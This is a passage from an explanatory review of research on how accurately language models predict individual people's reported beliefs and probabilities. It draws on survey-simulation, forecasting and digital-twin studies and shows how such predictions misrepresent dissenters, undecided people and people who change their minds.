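Demographics accounted for most of the accuracy in predicting people's survival expectations, probably because those expectations depend heavily on age. The extra answers helped much more with predicting work plans, but the random forest still outperformed the language model. Based on the squared correlations, the language model explained about 8% of the variance in work plans and the forest about 19%.

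Like Ahn and colleagues' ridge regression, the forest was trained on other people's answers to the same question. Its advantage can't come from predicting the average answer more accurately, because correlation doesn't measure that. But it could come from having learned which facts matter most for that question. The result shows that the survey contained useful information that the language model didn't use, but not that the model could have used it without similar training.

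More information about a person can improve individual predictions without making the simulated group more realistic, so checking only the spread of predictions can miss the improvement. In the same study, the 175 answers didn't bring the spread of predictions closer to the spread of people's actual answers on depression or life satisfaction. But they raised the correlation for life satisfaction from 0.31 to 0.49 and improved predictions of who had felt depressed.

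Researchers can also keep the answers the same and change how the model receives them. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to turn a person's survey answers into 32 numbers, and another to use those numbers to adjust a language model's internal calculations. On questions from the World Values Survey, this method was 2.61 percentage points more accurate than putting the same answers in the prompt. Prompting may therefore leave some of the information in the answers unused, but it's unclear whether the new method represents individuals any better. Its advantage was only 0.32 points on questions where people were most divided, and both methods gained equally from having the right person's answers instead of someone else's.

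The opinions the models wrote give clearer evidence of misuse. When Xu and colleagues put people's general beliefs about the world in the prompt, the model repeated those beliefs in 77.6% of its texts, and it sometimes argued for the wrong side.

Too much information might also make predictions worse. Malone and colleagues found that performance mostly declined for users with more than 50 earlier opinions in the prompt. Short records can't explain this decline, but another possible explanation is that people who take part in so many debates are harder to predict.

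A better test would use the same people throughout while adding information to their records. If neither the language model nor a trained predictor improved until the record included the person's earlier answer to the same question, the earlier records had lacked the necessary information. If the trained predictor kept improving while the language model levelled off, the language model was not using information in the record. Asking people the question twice would show how much of the remaining error was noise. The Dutch survey could support such a test because it repeats many of its questions, but Jia and colleagues instead predicted answers to the repeated questions from one-off surveys, and vice versa.

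### What to ask first

A question is worth asking if its possible answers would lead to different predictions. Suppose the assistant thinks Ana's credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.80. Its best estimate is 0.50, with an expected squared error of 0.090. Suppose also that, if asked whether she plans to bring an umbrella, she would say yes with probability 0.9 when her credence is 0.80 and 0.3 when it is 0.20. Her answer would then reduce the expected error to 0.056. Asking whether she likes the colour of the tent would leave the error at 0.090, while asking for her credence would reduce it almost to zero.

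Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, automated this kind of choice. They trained a language model on many people's answers to opinion polls, then had it simulate how a new person might answer each question. The system asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, and chooses again after each answer. It predicted people's other answers better than a system that asked the questions most similar in meaning to the ones it had to predict. Compared with choosing questions at random, this method helped most when the person held a view that fewer than 30% of people shared, which is the kind of view an assistant is most likely to get wrong by guessing.

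A few well-chosen questions can replace a long questionnaire. Xu and colleagues found that on the World Values Survey, one question gave 43.5% of the benefit of using all 131 available answers, two gave 70.1% and about eight gave 93.5%. But their figures seem to imply that the full set improved accuracy by only about three percentage points. On a different survey, about eight of the 33 available questions gave only 62.5% of the benefit. Asking a few questions works best when many answers reflect the same few values, which is less likely for beliefs about rain, parcels and street fairs.

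In Twin-2K-500, a person's own earlier answer predicted their later answer much better than the language model did, so the assistant should start by asking Ana any question it can foresee. It should save her exact words, the number she gives, the date, and what she had seen by then. It will also need that answer as a starting point if she later changes her mind.

When the assistant can't foresee the question, it should ask her about the subjects it will probably have to speak about for her, especially those where her view may be unusual. For the fair, it could ask how much she trusts the local forecast and how often she thinks it rains in that month. Her politics and religion are worth asking about if those subjects are likely to come up, but they will do little to predict her view of Saturday's weather. A long personality test is a lower priority.

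## How well do models predict the probabilities people report?

Most of the evidence so far concerns what people want, do or are like. A more direct test is to have a model predict a probability that someone has reported. Few datasets allow this, because the test requires many people to state their beliefs as numbers, preferably more than once.

### A survey that asks for probabilities

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run its Survey of Consumer Expectations every month since June 2013. About 1,200 to 1,300 heads of US households answer online, each for up to a year. On some questions, they give a single chance from 0% to 100%, such as their chance of losing their job in the next 12 months, of finding an acceptable new one within three months if they lost it, or of moving house within a year.

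For inflation, people divide 100 points among ten ranges. Five cover rising prices, from 0–2% up to 12% or more, and the other five cover falling prices in the same steps. The answers show both what someone expects and how unsure they are. Two people might both expect inflation of about 3%, but one might put all 100 points on 2–4% while the other spreads them over six ranges.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) used this survey and five others to test how well 13 language models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 astra, predict the finances, decisions and expectations of US households. Five of the 32 tasks involved predicting probabilities, and each model answered at most 200 cases per task.

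The prompts for these tasks included the person's age, education, region, income bracket and skill with numbers, and usually some details of their work and finances. They also included recent national figures for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Most importantly, they included a probability the person had already reported. In four tasks, this was the person's answer to the same question a month earlier. One prompt described a 58-year-old who had reported a 30% chance of moving house within a year. The model had to predict the person's answer a month later, which was 0%.

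The fifth task asked people with a mortgage how likely they would be to move within three years if, hypothetically, they could keep their current interest rate. For this task, the prompt included the chance of moving within three years that the person had reported in the same survey without that condition.

### Measuring the distance between two beliefs

Huang and colleagues scored these predictions by total variation distance. If p_b is the probability the person gives to range b and p̂_b is the model's prediction of it, the distance is

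TV = ½ × the sum of |p̂_b − p_b| over all the ranges.

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose the organisers want to know how heavy the rain will be, and the assistant answers for Ana.

| | Dry | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Assistant | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

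The differences add up to 0.40, and the total variation distance is half of that, 0.20. This is also the largest gap between their probabilities for any event made up of these ranges. Here that event is rain of any kind, which Ana gives a probability of 0.70 and the assistant 0.90. On a yes-or-no question, the distance is the gap between the two probabilities of "yes".

The measure ignores how far apart the ranges are. If the assistant had moved 0.20 from "dry" to "heavy rain" and left "light rain" unchanged, the distance would still be 0.20, though the mistake would matter more to someone selling cakes.

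A person's own reports can change a lot in a month. In June, one 66-year-old in the survey gave half of the points to inflation of 2–4% and a quarter to 4–8%. In July, the same person gave a fifth to 2–4% and three quarters to 4–8%. The distance between the two reports is 0.55.

### No model beat last month's answer

The benchmark compares the models with a no-change baseline, which predicts that people will repeat the probability given in the prompt. On the probability tasks, no model did better than this baseline. The table shows average distances, where lower is better.

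| Prediction | All five tasks | Four ordinary tasks | Mortgage task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.139 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| GPT-6 astra | 0.139 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.144 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Boosted trees | 0.141 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.229 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned, 16 answers averaged | 0.142 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The overall averages for the leading models have standard errors of about 0.005, so the differences among them are small. A distance of 0.14 would mean an error of 14 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. That isn't bad for a prediction of someone's private estimate, but the models had that person's recent estimate and could have matched the baseline by copying it.

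Huang and colleagues attribute the result to how often people repeat their previous answers. On the four ordinary tasks, 26.9% of the reports were identical to the previous month's. GPT-5.6 sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted the changed reports better than the baseline did, but this gain was smaller than their loss on the unchanged reports.

Small errors on unchanged answers can give a model a higher average error than the baseline, even if the model predicts the changed answers better. Suppose 27 of 100 people repeat their earlier answer and the other 73 change it by 20 points on average. A baseline that predicts everyone will repeat their answer has an average error of 14.6 points. A model that is off by an average of 19 points on the changed answers and 5 points on the unchanged ones has an average error of 15.2 points.

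People round their answers, so a person may report the same probability twice even though their belief has changed slightly. The assistant should still report the number the person gives.

### How much depends on the scoring

Total variation distance favours copying the last answer more than some other measures would. On a yes-or-no question, it is the absolute difference between the predicted and reported probabilities, so the prediction with the lowest expected error is the median of the person's possible answers. The last answer will often be that median if the person has a fair chance of repeating it exactly and could otherwise go up or down.

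Suppose Ana said last month that she had a 60% chance of moving house within a year, and that this month there is a 35% chance she will say 20%, a 27% chance she will repeat 60%, and a 38% chance she will say 70%. Her answer will probably change, but the median of this distribution is still 60%.

| Prediction | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, her last answer | 0.178 | 0.060 |
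| 0.50, close to the average of her possible answers | 0.208 | 0.049 |

The no-change baseline, which repeats a person's last answer, has a lower absolute error than a prediction moved towards the average, but a higher squared error. A model that moved sensibly towards the average could therefore do worse than the baseline in this benchmark, but better under a Brier-style score. So the result is good evidence that models predict little better than a recent answer does on this measure, but weaker evidence that they can't predict anything about how people's beliefs change.

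The baseline was also unusually hard to beat on these tasks because the earlier answers were so recent. Most models beat it on tasks with numerical answers, such as household spending, and Fable 5.1's error was 12.2% lower than the baseline's. But the spending figures in those prompts were at least three months old, and another survey's inflation expectations were six to eight months old, so the models had more room to improve on them.

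### What training adds

The boosted trees in the table are many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Huang and colleagues trained them separately for each task, on up to 400,000 examples, using the same facts the language models received. The boosted trees ranked first over the whole benchmark and cut the baseline's error by 19% on numerical tasks, but they did no better than the best language models on probabilities.

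In the European survey discussed earlier, by contrast, a trained predictor was much better than a language model at predicting older people's chances of working past 63. The language model was small, and its prompts didn't include an earlier answer to the same question. When neither a trained predictor nor the strongest language models predict better than the person's last answer does, the rest of the record probably contains little usable information about how the answer will change. A conversation with a landlord or a partner, which the survey never recorded, may have changed a person's answer about moving house from 30% to 0%.

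Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that anyone can download, on about 100,000 answers from the ordinary tasks. The best version used a training rule that penalises predictions more the further they are from the right answer. With 16 predictions averaged for each case, this version reduced the distance on the four ordinary probability tasks from 0.25 to 0.14, slightly better than Fable 5.1. The fine-tuned model may have learned, among other things, how close people usually stay to their last answer.

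The improvement carried over poorly to the mortgage question, which wasn't in the training data. The small model's score on that question went from 0.15 to 0.14, while Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 astra scored 0.11 without special training. This comparison is more relevant to Ana's assistant, which will often have to answer questions that no survey has asked thousands of people.

### Predicting finance chiefs

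The New York Fed publishes individual answers to its survey, so a model might have seen some of them in training. Huang and colleagues found no large drop in accuracy on numerical tasks for data released after the models' training, which suggests that memorised answers don't explain those results. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) largely avoids the problem by using unpublished answers.

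The data come from a quarterly survey of chief financial officers (CFOs). For 6,075 responses between 2002 and 2025, GPT-5.4 played the CFO of a particular company on a particular date and rated that person's optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. Because these ratings aren't probabilities, the study is only indirect evidence about credences, but it is one of the few that follow the same people's expectations over many years.

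The prompt described the company and told the model to use only information from before the survey date. It also included up to 12 of the CFO's recent answers and the model's earlier predictions of them. The model could search the web, so it might have found later news. To check for this, Graham and colleagues looked at the survey from early 2020, just before the pandemic hit the US economy. The optimism the model predicted didn't fall, so there was no sign that it had used later information.

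That is only one quarter, but other results also suggest that the model wasn't getting the answers by searching. Gemma 4, an open model without web access, did almost as well as GPT-5.4. Removing web search from GPT-5.4's prompt also made little difference, as the table shows for 3,594 of the responses.

| Information given to the model | Variation in CFOs' answers explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile | 9.5% |
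| Web search | 9.5% |
| Company profile and web search | 9.6% |
| The CFO's own earlier answers | 30.8% |
| Earlier answers and company profile | 35.7% |
| All three | 37.5% |

The CFO's own history contributed about three times as much to the predictions as everything else combined. Results for the full sample fit this pattern, with the model explaining 10% of the variation among CFOs with no earlier answers on record, 33% among those with one to three, and 49% among those with more. The table is better evidence because it uses the same responses throughout, whereas these groups contain different people, and regular respondents may be more predictable anyway.

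### Is the model doing more than copying?

Among CFOs who had also answered the previous quarter, the model's score helped predict the new answer even after Graham and colleagues controlled for the previous one, so the model wasn't just repeating the CFO's last answer. The model also had some success predicting when a particular CFO would be more optimistic than usual. After the researchers removed each company's average and each quarter's average, a model score 10 points higher went with an actual answer about 2.8 points higher.

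But a model can improve on the last answer without understanding how a CFO thinks. Suppose Ana rates her optimism at 60, 65 and 85 three quarters in a row. If the 85 partly reflected a good week, the average of 70 may predict her next answer better than 85 does. The prompts gave the model both the individual answers and their average. A harder test would compare the model with a simple formula that combines someone's recent answers, giving the newest ones more weight.

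The percentages above show how well the scores predict people's answers after a statistical adjustment that corrects for scores being too high, too low or too spread out. Without that correction, the model does only slightly better than guessing the overall average of 60 for every CFO. The averages, spreads and correlation that Graham and colleagues report for all 6,075 responses imply that the model's typical miss was about 17.0 points, compared with 17.6 for guessing the average. A straight-line correction would reduce the model's typical miss to about 15.1 points.

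An assistant working for one person can't easily make that correction, because fitting the line requires many pairs of predictions and real answers. Ana's answers could eventually provide enough pairs, but only if someone keeps asking her questions.

The model explained 24% of the variation in CFOs' optimism about their own companies, but only 7% of the variation in their revenue growth forecasts. Graham and colleagues point out that growth forecasts are much more volatile than optimism ratings. CFOs also have information about pending orders and internal costs that the model doesn't have.

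### Simulating professional forecasters

Professional economic forecasters might be easier to imitate, since they publish their reasoning and work from the same statistics, but most studies of them have only compared a simulated panel with the real one.

*Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen and colleagues, 2025) built personas from the education, employers and roles of forecasters on a US panel. According to Graham and colleagues, the simulation reproduced some important features of the panel's forecasts, but the individual forecasts were more tightly clustered than the real ones in most of the quarters and variables reported. The survey's responses are anonymous, so Hansen and colleagues couldn't give each persona the past answers of the forecaster it was based on.

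*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) simulated a much larger panel for the euro area, with GPT-4o answering 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly survey as 2,368 invented economists. The simulated panel's median forecast was about as close to what the economy later did as that of the human panel, which had fewer than 60 members in a typical round. This comparison doesn't measure how closely the model matched any forecaster's beliefs. The prompts also included past median forecasts from the human panel, which would have helped the model stay near the consensus.

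The invented economists hardly disagreed with one another. The typical spread (standard deviation) of their forecasts for current-year inflation was 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for people. For long-term unemployment, it was 0.02, compared with 0.58. When Iadisernia and Camassa removed the personas, the forecasts were just as accurate. The simulation matched the centre of the human panel but not its spread, and the design couldn't show whether it matched any individual.

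Hansen and colleagues did find that removing personas made forecasts less accurate. Their personas described real panel members, while the European ones came from a general collection of invented experts. This may explain why the results differ. Neither result shows that a persona made the model's forecast closer to the forecast of the person it described.

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, an earlier study of ordinary households, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) did compare simulated answers with those of the matching people. They gave GPT-3.5 the demographics of respondents to a Bank of England survey, along with recent price rises, and asked what each person thought inflation was and would be. The combined answers tracked the survey fairly well over short periods, but the match for individuals was "rather weak". The model is now very old, and the prompts didn't include people's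 earlier answers. Given how much earlier answers helped with the CFOs, a newer model without them might not do much better.

The European Central Bank's survey also asks forecasters for probability distributions, but Iadisernia and Camassa used only the single best forecasts and left the distributions for future work. No one seems to have published a test yet of whether a language model can predict the probabilities that an individual professional forecaster reports.

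### Beliefs that these surveys don't reach

Direct tests of reported probabilities therefore come mostly from household economics, with a few questions about retirement and survival. They don't include beliefs about who will win an election, whether a scientific theory is true or whether a marriage will last. Models could do better on some of these, since a person's party may be a good clue to how likely they think a particular candidate is to win. But this is a guess, because people can strongly prefer a candidate without being confident that the candidate will win.

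The people in these datasets also differ from Ana because they have agreed to put their beliefs into numbers, and many have done so for months. The benchmark's main test of inflation beliefs excluded anyone who had no report from the previous month or whose probabilities were spread most widely or most narrowly. People who find such questions baffling, or who answer once and give up, are therefore less likely to appear in the results.

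The biggest difference is the information the model has. An assistant that has only Ana's messages, with no earlier probabilities from her, is more like the model predicting a CFO with no earlier answers, except that it has free text instead of a company profile. None of the studies in this section used free text as the only source of information about a person. Di Cursi and colleagues did so to predict personality scores, and found clear signs of individual prediction only for certain combinations of model and trait, most convincingly with GPT-4. Posts from last year can still be evidence of someone's personality, which is usually much more stable than a belief about Saturday's weather, but Ana's messages from last year contain almost no information about what weather she expects this week.

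## Whose views, and which views, are misrepresented?

When a model has no recent answer from Ana, it infers her view from what people like her tend to think. This misrepresents her if the model is mistaken about people like her, if she disagrees with them, or if she hasn't made up her mind. More data about similar people would correct the model's mistakes about the group, but it wouldn't show that Ana disagrees with them or is undecided.

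### Groups that models get wrong

Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared the opinions of two early models, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, with Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. According to the online literature notes *AI-generated survey data*, every group of people represented the public better than any of the models did, and training on human feedback made the match worse. Suchecki and Florès report that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models also flatten groups, making their members seem more alike than they are.

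Pew has since tested digital twins against high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Such a sample would include few Republicans who disagree with most other Republicans.

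Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, reached a similar conclusion after four experiments. It has a commercial interest in finding that people can't be replaced, but Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, say they designed the last experiment to give digital twins their best chance. Verasight also compared synthetic data with election results. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data typically missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points in 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day.

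For the fourth experiment, Morris and colleagues created 1,000 simulated people with demographics taken from real US census records. The records don't include party, ideology, 2024 vote, news habits or people's views of their own finances, so the researchers filled these in using statistical models trained on about 15,000 survey respondents. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions.

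| Group | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 |
| Groups by education | 7.6 to 9.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

The error is smallest for the population as a whole because errors in different groups partly cancel. If a model overstates support for a policy by 12 points among Democrats and understates it by 12 points among an equal number of Republicans, its figure for the two groups combined is exactly right.

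Accuracy also depended on the question. The simulation was off by about two points on approval of President Trump, a subject of thousands of published polls, but by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained. In Verasight's third experiment, GPT-5.2 was off by an average of 14.5 points across 52 questions on politics and other subjects such as health care, education and technology.

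The early finding that models represent some groups better than others has held up in much newer models, and Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in their digital twins. But the groups that fare worst vary between studies. Republicans stand out in Pew's results, while Verasight's largest party error was for Democrats. In Verasight's first experiment, estimates of Black and Hispanic respondents' opinions were off by about 15 points, yet in its fourth, the model correctly identified how strongly Black voters lean Democratic. The size of a person's group is therefore not a reliable guide to whether an assistant is safe for that person.

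Errors for very small groups also need careful reading. They reached 30 points in the first experiment, but in a group of ten, a model misses by that much if it gets just three people wrong in the same direction.

### Exaggerated groups and blurred groups

Pew found that digital twins exaggerated the differences between groups. Verasight found that its simulation put each party too close to an even split, making Republicans look less conservative and Democrats less liberal than they are. The same model can make either error, depending on how researchers ask for its predictions.

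Suppose 80% of a town's stallholders and 25% of its drivers want to close the high street for the fair. A model that underestimates this difference might give each stallholder a 65% chance of being in favour and each driver a 40% chance.

| | Stallholders in favour | Drivers in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| Average of the model's probabilities | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
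| Model's most likely answer for each person | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Averaging the probabilities blurs the differences between the groups. If the model instead has to choose one answer per person, it chooses "in favour" for every stallholder and "against" for every driver, so each group looks unanimous. Verasight used probabilities, which fits the blurring it found. To confirm this explanation, someone would need to ask the same simulated people the same questions using both methods.

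Verasight's method may also have blurred the parties by filling in each political trait with a separate statistical model. A simulated Republican could then end up with a voting record that few real Republicans have, and GPT-5.4 would reasonably give such a person middling views. This could also explain why GPT-5.4 didn't blur Black voters, young people or college graduates, which Morris and colleagues call a paradox. Their race, age and education came from real census records rather than statistical models.

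Asking the model for probabilities is the better choice for Ana's assistant, because they show how unsure the model is about her answer. But the assistant shouldn't report that uncertainty as Ana's own.

### People who disagree with their profile

A model could reproduce every group's average exactly and still misrepresent anyone who differs from it. Suchecki and Florès measured the extent of this for 500 people from each of the 28 countries in the European Social Survey. For each of these 14,000 people, they built a simulated respondent from the person's recorded attributes and compared its answers to 15 attitude questions with the person's own. They also estimated the typical answer for each set of attributes by predicting people's answers from those attributes.

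| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the persona, relative to all variance in people's answers | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance due to the persona, relative to the source's own variance | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | | 0.28 | 0.26 |

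The persona accounts for about a fifth of the variance in people's answers. In the simulated answers, it produces two to three times as much variation on the same scale, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. The second row is higher than the first for both models because the models' answers vary less overall than people's do, and the persona explains most of the variation that remains.

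A simulation can look realistic and still miss the individual. The models' answers are closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people's answers are, but a model that always gave the typical answer would have a correlation of only 0.44 with individuals. These models do worse than that because they get the typical answer partly wrong. Gemini's correlation with the typical answers is 0.59, and multiplying this by 0.44 gives 0.26, close to the 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès measured between Gemini and individuals. So almost all of the match with individuals comes from predicting roughly what people with the same profile tend to say.

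Suppose a survey finds that cautious fair organisers give rain an average credence of 0.50 and easy-going ones 0.30, with wide variation within both groups. A model that exaggerates the effect of temperament gives 0.57 for every cautious organiser and 0.23 for every easy-going one, including those who dissent from their group. If the groups are the same size, the variance due to temperament is about 2.9 times as large in the model's answers as it is among people.

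Ana is easy-going, but her credence is 0.70 because she remembers last year's flooded cake stall.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate for Ana | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The exaggerating model | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| The true average for easy-going people | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Ana's own answer | 0.70 | 0 |

Correcting the exaggeration would remove only 0.07 of the error. The rest comes from something about Ana that her profile doesn't contain.

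Running the model again won't supply it either. Answers varied little between reruns in this study, and adding random variation would make the simulated population look more varied without matching the unusual answers to the right people.

The models also relied on different clues from the ones that matter most among people. Personal values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers, but more than half in Gemini's and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's. The clue closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence on the models' answers. Suchecki and Florès compare the model to a judge who guesses what someone thinks from a few facts about them and gives some of those facts too much weight.

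Deleting the attribute an assistant relies on too much may not stop it from stereotyping Ana. When the researchers in this study withheld the most influential attribute, the second most influential became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions. Withholding the top three removed about half of the variation that the persona explained. This made the answers depend less on the profile, but it added no information about the individual.

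People also combine views in ways that models rarely do. Suchecki and Florès calculated how many separate patterns a set of answers follows. With 15 questions, the number would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and 1 if a single trait determined them all. The number was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, studied the same kind of problem in 28 models, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey.

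Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), whose work Suchecki and Florès describe, instead looked for the simulated respondent most similar to each real person across a whole survey. All six models they tested left some people without a close match. Under the study's main settings, the models did worse than picking each answer at random according to how often people in general give it. Picking answers this way ignores every connection between beliefs, but it doesn't rule out unusual combinations.

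Almost everyone holds a dissenting view on some subject. In the European study, about four fifths of the variance in people's answers is not explained by their recorded profiles, though some of that is noise that wouldn't recur if they were asked again. Even if half of all the variance were noise, the profile would explain only about 38% of the rest, compared with roughly 70% of the variance in each model's answers.

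A model's overall estimate can be close even when it gets many individuals' views wrong. In Verasight's first experiment, GPT-4o-mini's estimate of Trump's approval was off by only about four points, but the model misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of him as approving.

Suchecki and Florès conclude that simulated respondents can help test questionnaires and compare broad sections of a population, but that their results don't support using simulated respondents as individual twins. They tested two fairly small models and gave them survey attributes, so the conclusion may be too strong for an assistant that has more information about a person. Park and colleagues' simulations gave less generic answers when they had interviews and earlier survey answers. If Ana's assistant has her message about the flooded stall, it has the information missing from her profile.

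### People who don't know

In Verasight's first experiment, about 3% of people answered "don't know", but even the best model almost never did, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The experiment had 1,500 respondents, so 3% is about 45 people. Missing their "don't know" answers barely affects the model's overall accuracy, but it means the model gives nearly all of them an opinion they didn't express.

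This can happen even if the model accurately estimates how common the answer is. Suppose it correctly gives people like Ana a 50% chance of supporting a new zoning rule, a 45% chance of opposing it and a 5% chance of answering "don't know". If it has to give the most likely answer, it will output "support" every time. Asking for probabilities instead would correct the group's total of "don't know" answers, but it wouldn't identify which people are unsure.

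Other uncommon answers can disappear for the same reason. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* found that the model systematically omitted some options on questions where people could select several. It highlights the options that more than 5% of people selected but the model selected less than 1% of the time.

Sometimes a model's instructions don't allow it to say that it doesn't know a person's view. In their misinformation study *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) told models to make their best estimate if a profile lacked information, and never to reply "unknown". That makes sense when the analysis needs a number for every simulated person. But the same instruction would require Ana's assistant to invent a view for her on anything she had never mentioned.

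Neutral answers are harder to interpret, because the middle of a scale can mean that someone is indifferent, torn or simply unsure. A model that predicts averages may use it too often, because the average of a sharply divided group is neutral. A model that picks the most common answer may use the middle too rarely. (Studies of persuasion have found simulated people taking neutral positions too often.)

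### People with mixed views

To represent someone with a mixed view, a model has to weigh the reasons on both sides as that person would. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, tested this with 100 people's answers to 16 World Values Survey questions about gender, politics and religion. They gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 each person's basic demographics. In one method, the model answered directly as the person. In another, it wrote out its reasoning first.

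Yu and colleagues also designed a method to bring out conflicting considerations. For each demographic fact, the model produced five claims that might be relevant to the question and summarised where the claims agreed and disagreed. It then used all the summaries to choose an answer.

One question was whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. A man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education agreed that it is. The model generated two opposing claims, one that boys benefit more because of what society expects and the other that education matters equally for both. It then predicted that he would disagree, on the grounds that he believed in equal access.

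None of the methods was much better than guessing. Exact accuracy ranged from 29% to 42% on the gender and politics questions. Considering more claims made the answers more varied but not reliably more accurate. On the gender questions, GPT-4o mini's distribution of answers moved closer to the real one, while its accuracy for individuals fell from 40% to 30%.

On half of the questions, the models' claims all supported one side, whatever the person's background. For example, the models produced only claims in favour of letting the government use video surveillance in public places, so they couldn't take into account any reservations the person had about it.

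Yu and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback entrenches some views, but they didn't compare models with and without that training. Suchecki and Florès note that feedback training is known to reduce the variety of a model's output, and consider it a plausible but unproven cause of low variation in simulated answers.

The experiment is small and the models are no longer new. It also tests a difficult version of the task, because the models had to guess both the person's considerations and how the person would weigh them. Ana's assistant might have a message saying the forecast looks bad but has been wrong all month, and would still have to decide how much the forecast's recent errors matter to her. If the assistant can't tell, it should pass on both points without turning them into a confident estimate.

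### Belief in false claims

To represent a person faithfully, a model also has to attribute to them beliefs that it would reject. Choi, Young and Ferrara used answers from 1,571 people in three surveys, two in the US and one in South Korea. The surveys covered 13 false claims about public health, climate change and pandemic politics, including the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals.

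In the public health survey, people rated each claim from 1 for "inaccurate" to 7 for "accurate", and said how willing they were to share it with friends or family. The researchers gave several models a profile of each person and had the models answer the same questions. Each profile covered the person's demographics, attitudes and habits (such as trust in science and social media use), and the people they discuss things with.

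The models reproduced the broad pattern of answers, and their answers correlated modestly with those of the individuals, though the results varied between models, prompts and surveys. Their mistakes resembled the over-determination in the European study. The profiles explained between 4% and 23% of the variance in belief and sharing among real people, but substantially more in the simulated answers. Compared with the human data, the models gave too much weight to attitudes and habits and very little to the person's social circle.

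Suppose Ben distrusts scientists but finds the Bluetooth claim ridiculous, while Chloe trusts scientists but has begun to believe the claim because her closest friends do. A model that relies too heavily on trust in science would probably get both wrong, predicting that Ben believes the claim and Chloe doesn't. Its average for the two might still be right, because the errors could cancel out.

Choi and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning and a collection of training text. They suggest that the distortions come from how that text presents misinformation. If articles about false beliefs often mention distrust of science and seldom mention a person's friends, a model could learn to do the same. This evidence is exploratory and doesn't show that the training text caused the errors.

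Belief and sharing were also more closely correlated in the models' responses than in people's. Among people, the correlation was 0.61 for the health claims, 0.42 for the climate claims and 0.34 for the political ones. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate.

An assistant that learns about Ana from what she forwards could misjudge her beliefs. If she sends her sister a rumour that the council has cancelled the fair, she may believe it, find it funny or want to know whether her sister has heard it too. Any message she wrote above the link is better evidence of her credence than the fact that she shared the rumour.

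## What happens when the person changes their mind?

An estimate of someone's credence that was right on Monday can be wrong by Thursday. Ana may have learned something that her assistant hasn't. The assistant may have the same information but misjudge how much it changed her mind. Or Ana may not have changed her mind, but the assistant's portrayal of her has drifted during a long conversation.

### How far new evidence moves a belief

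Changes of mind are easy to follow when Bayes' rule is written in terms of odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the statement is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if it is false.

Suppose the council is deciding whether to close the high street for the fair, and on Monday Ana's credence that it will agree is 0.30. Her odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. On Tuesday, a council officer phones to ask her for a map of the stalls. Ana thinks such a call is four times as likely if the council is going to agree as if it isn't, so her odds quadruple to about 1.71. Her new credence is 1.71/(1 + 1.71), or about 0.63.

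| | Monday | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Assistant that doesn't know about the call | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Assistant that thinks the call is only twice as likely if the council will agree | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Misjudging the evidence causes the largest error when the person is unsure. If Ana had started at 0.95, the call would have raised her probability to 0.99 and the assistant's estimate to 0.97.

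The errors can also build up. If a second, equally strong piece of evidence arrives before anyone asks Ana what she thinks, her credence rises to 0.87. The assistant still gives each piece half its weight and reaches only 0.63, so its error grows from 0.17 to 0.24.

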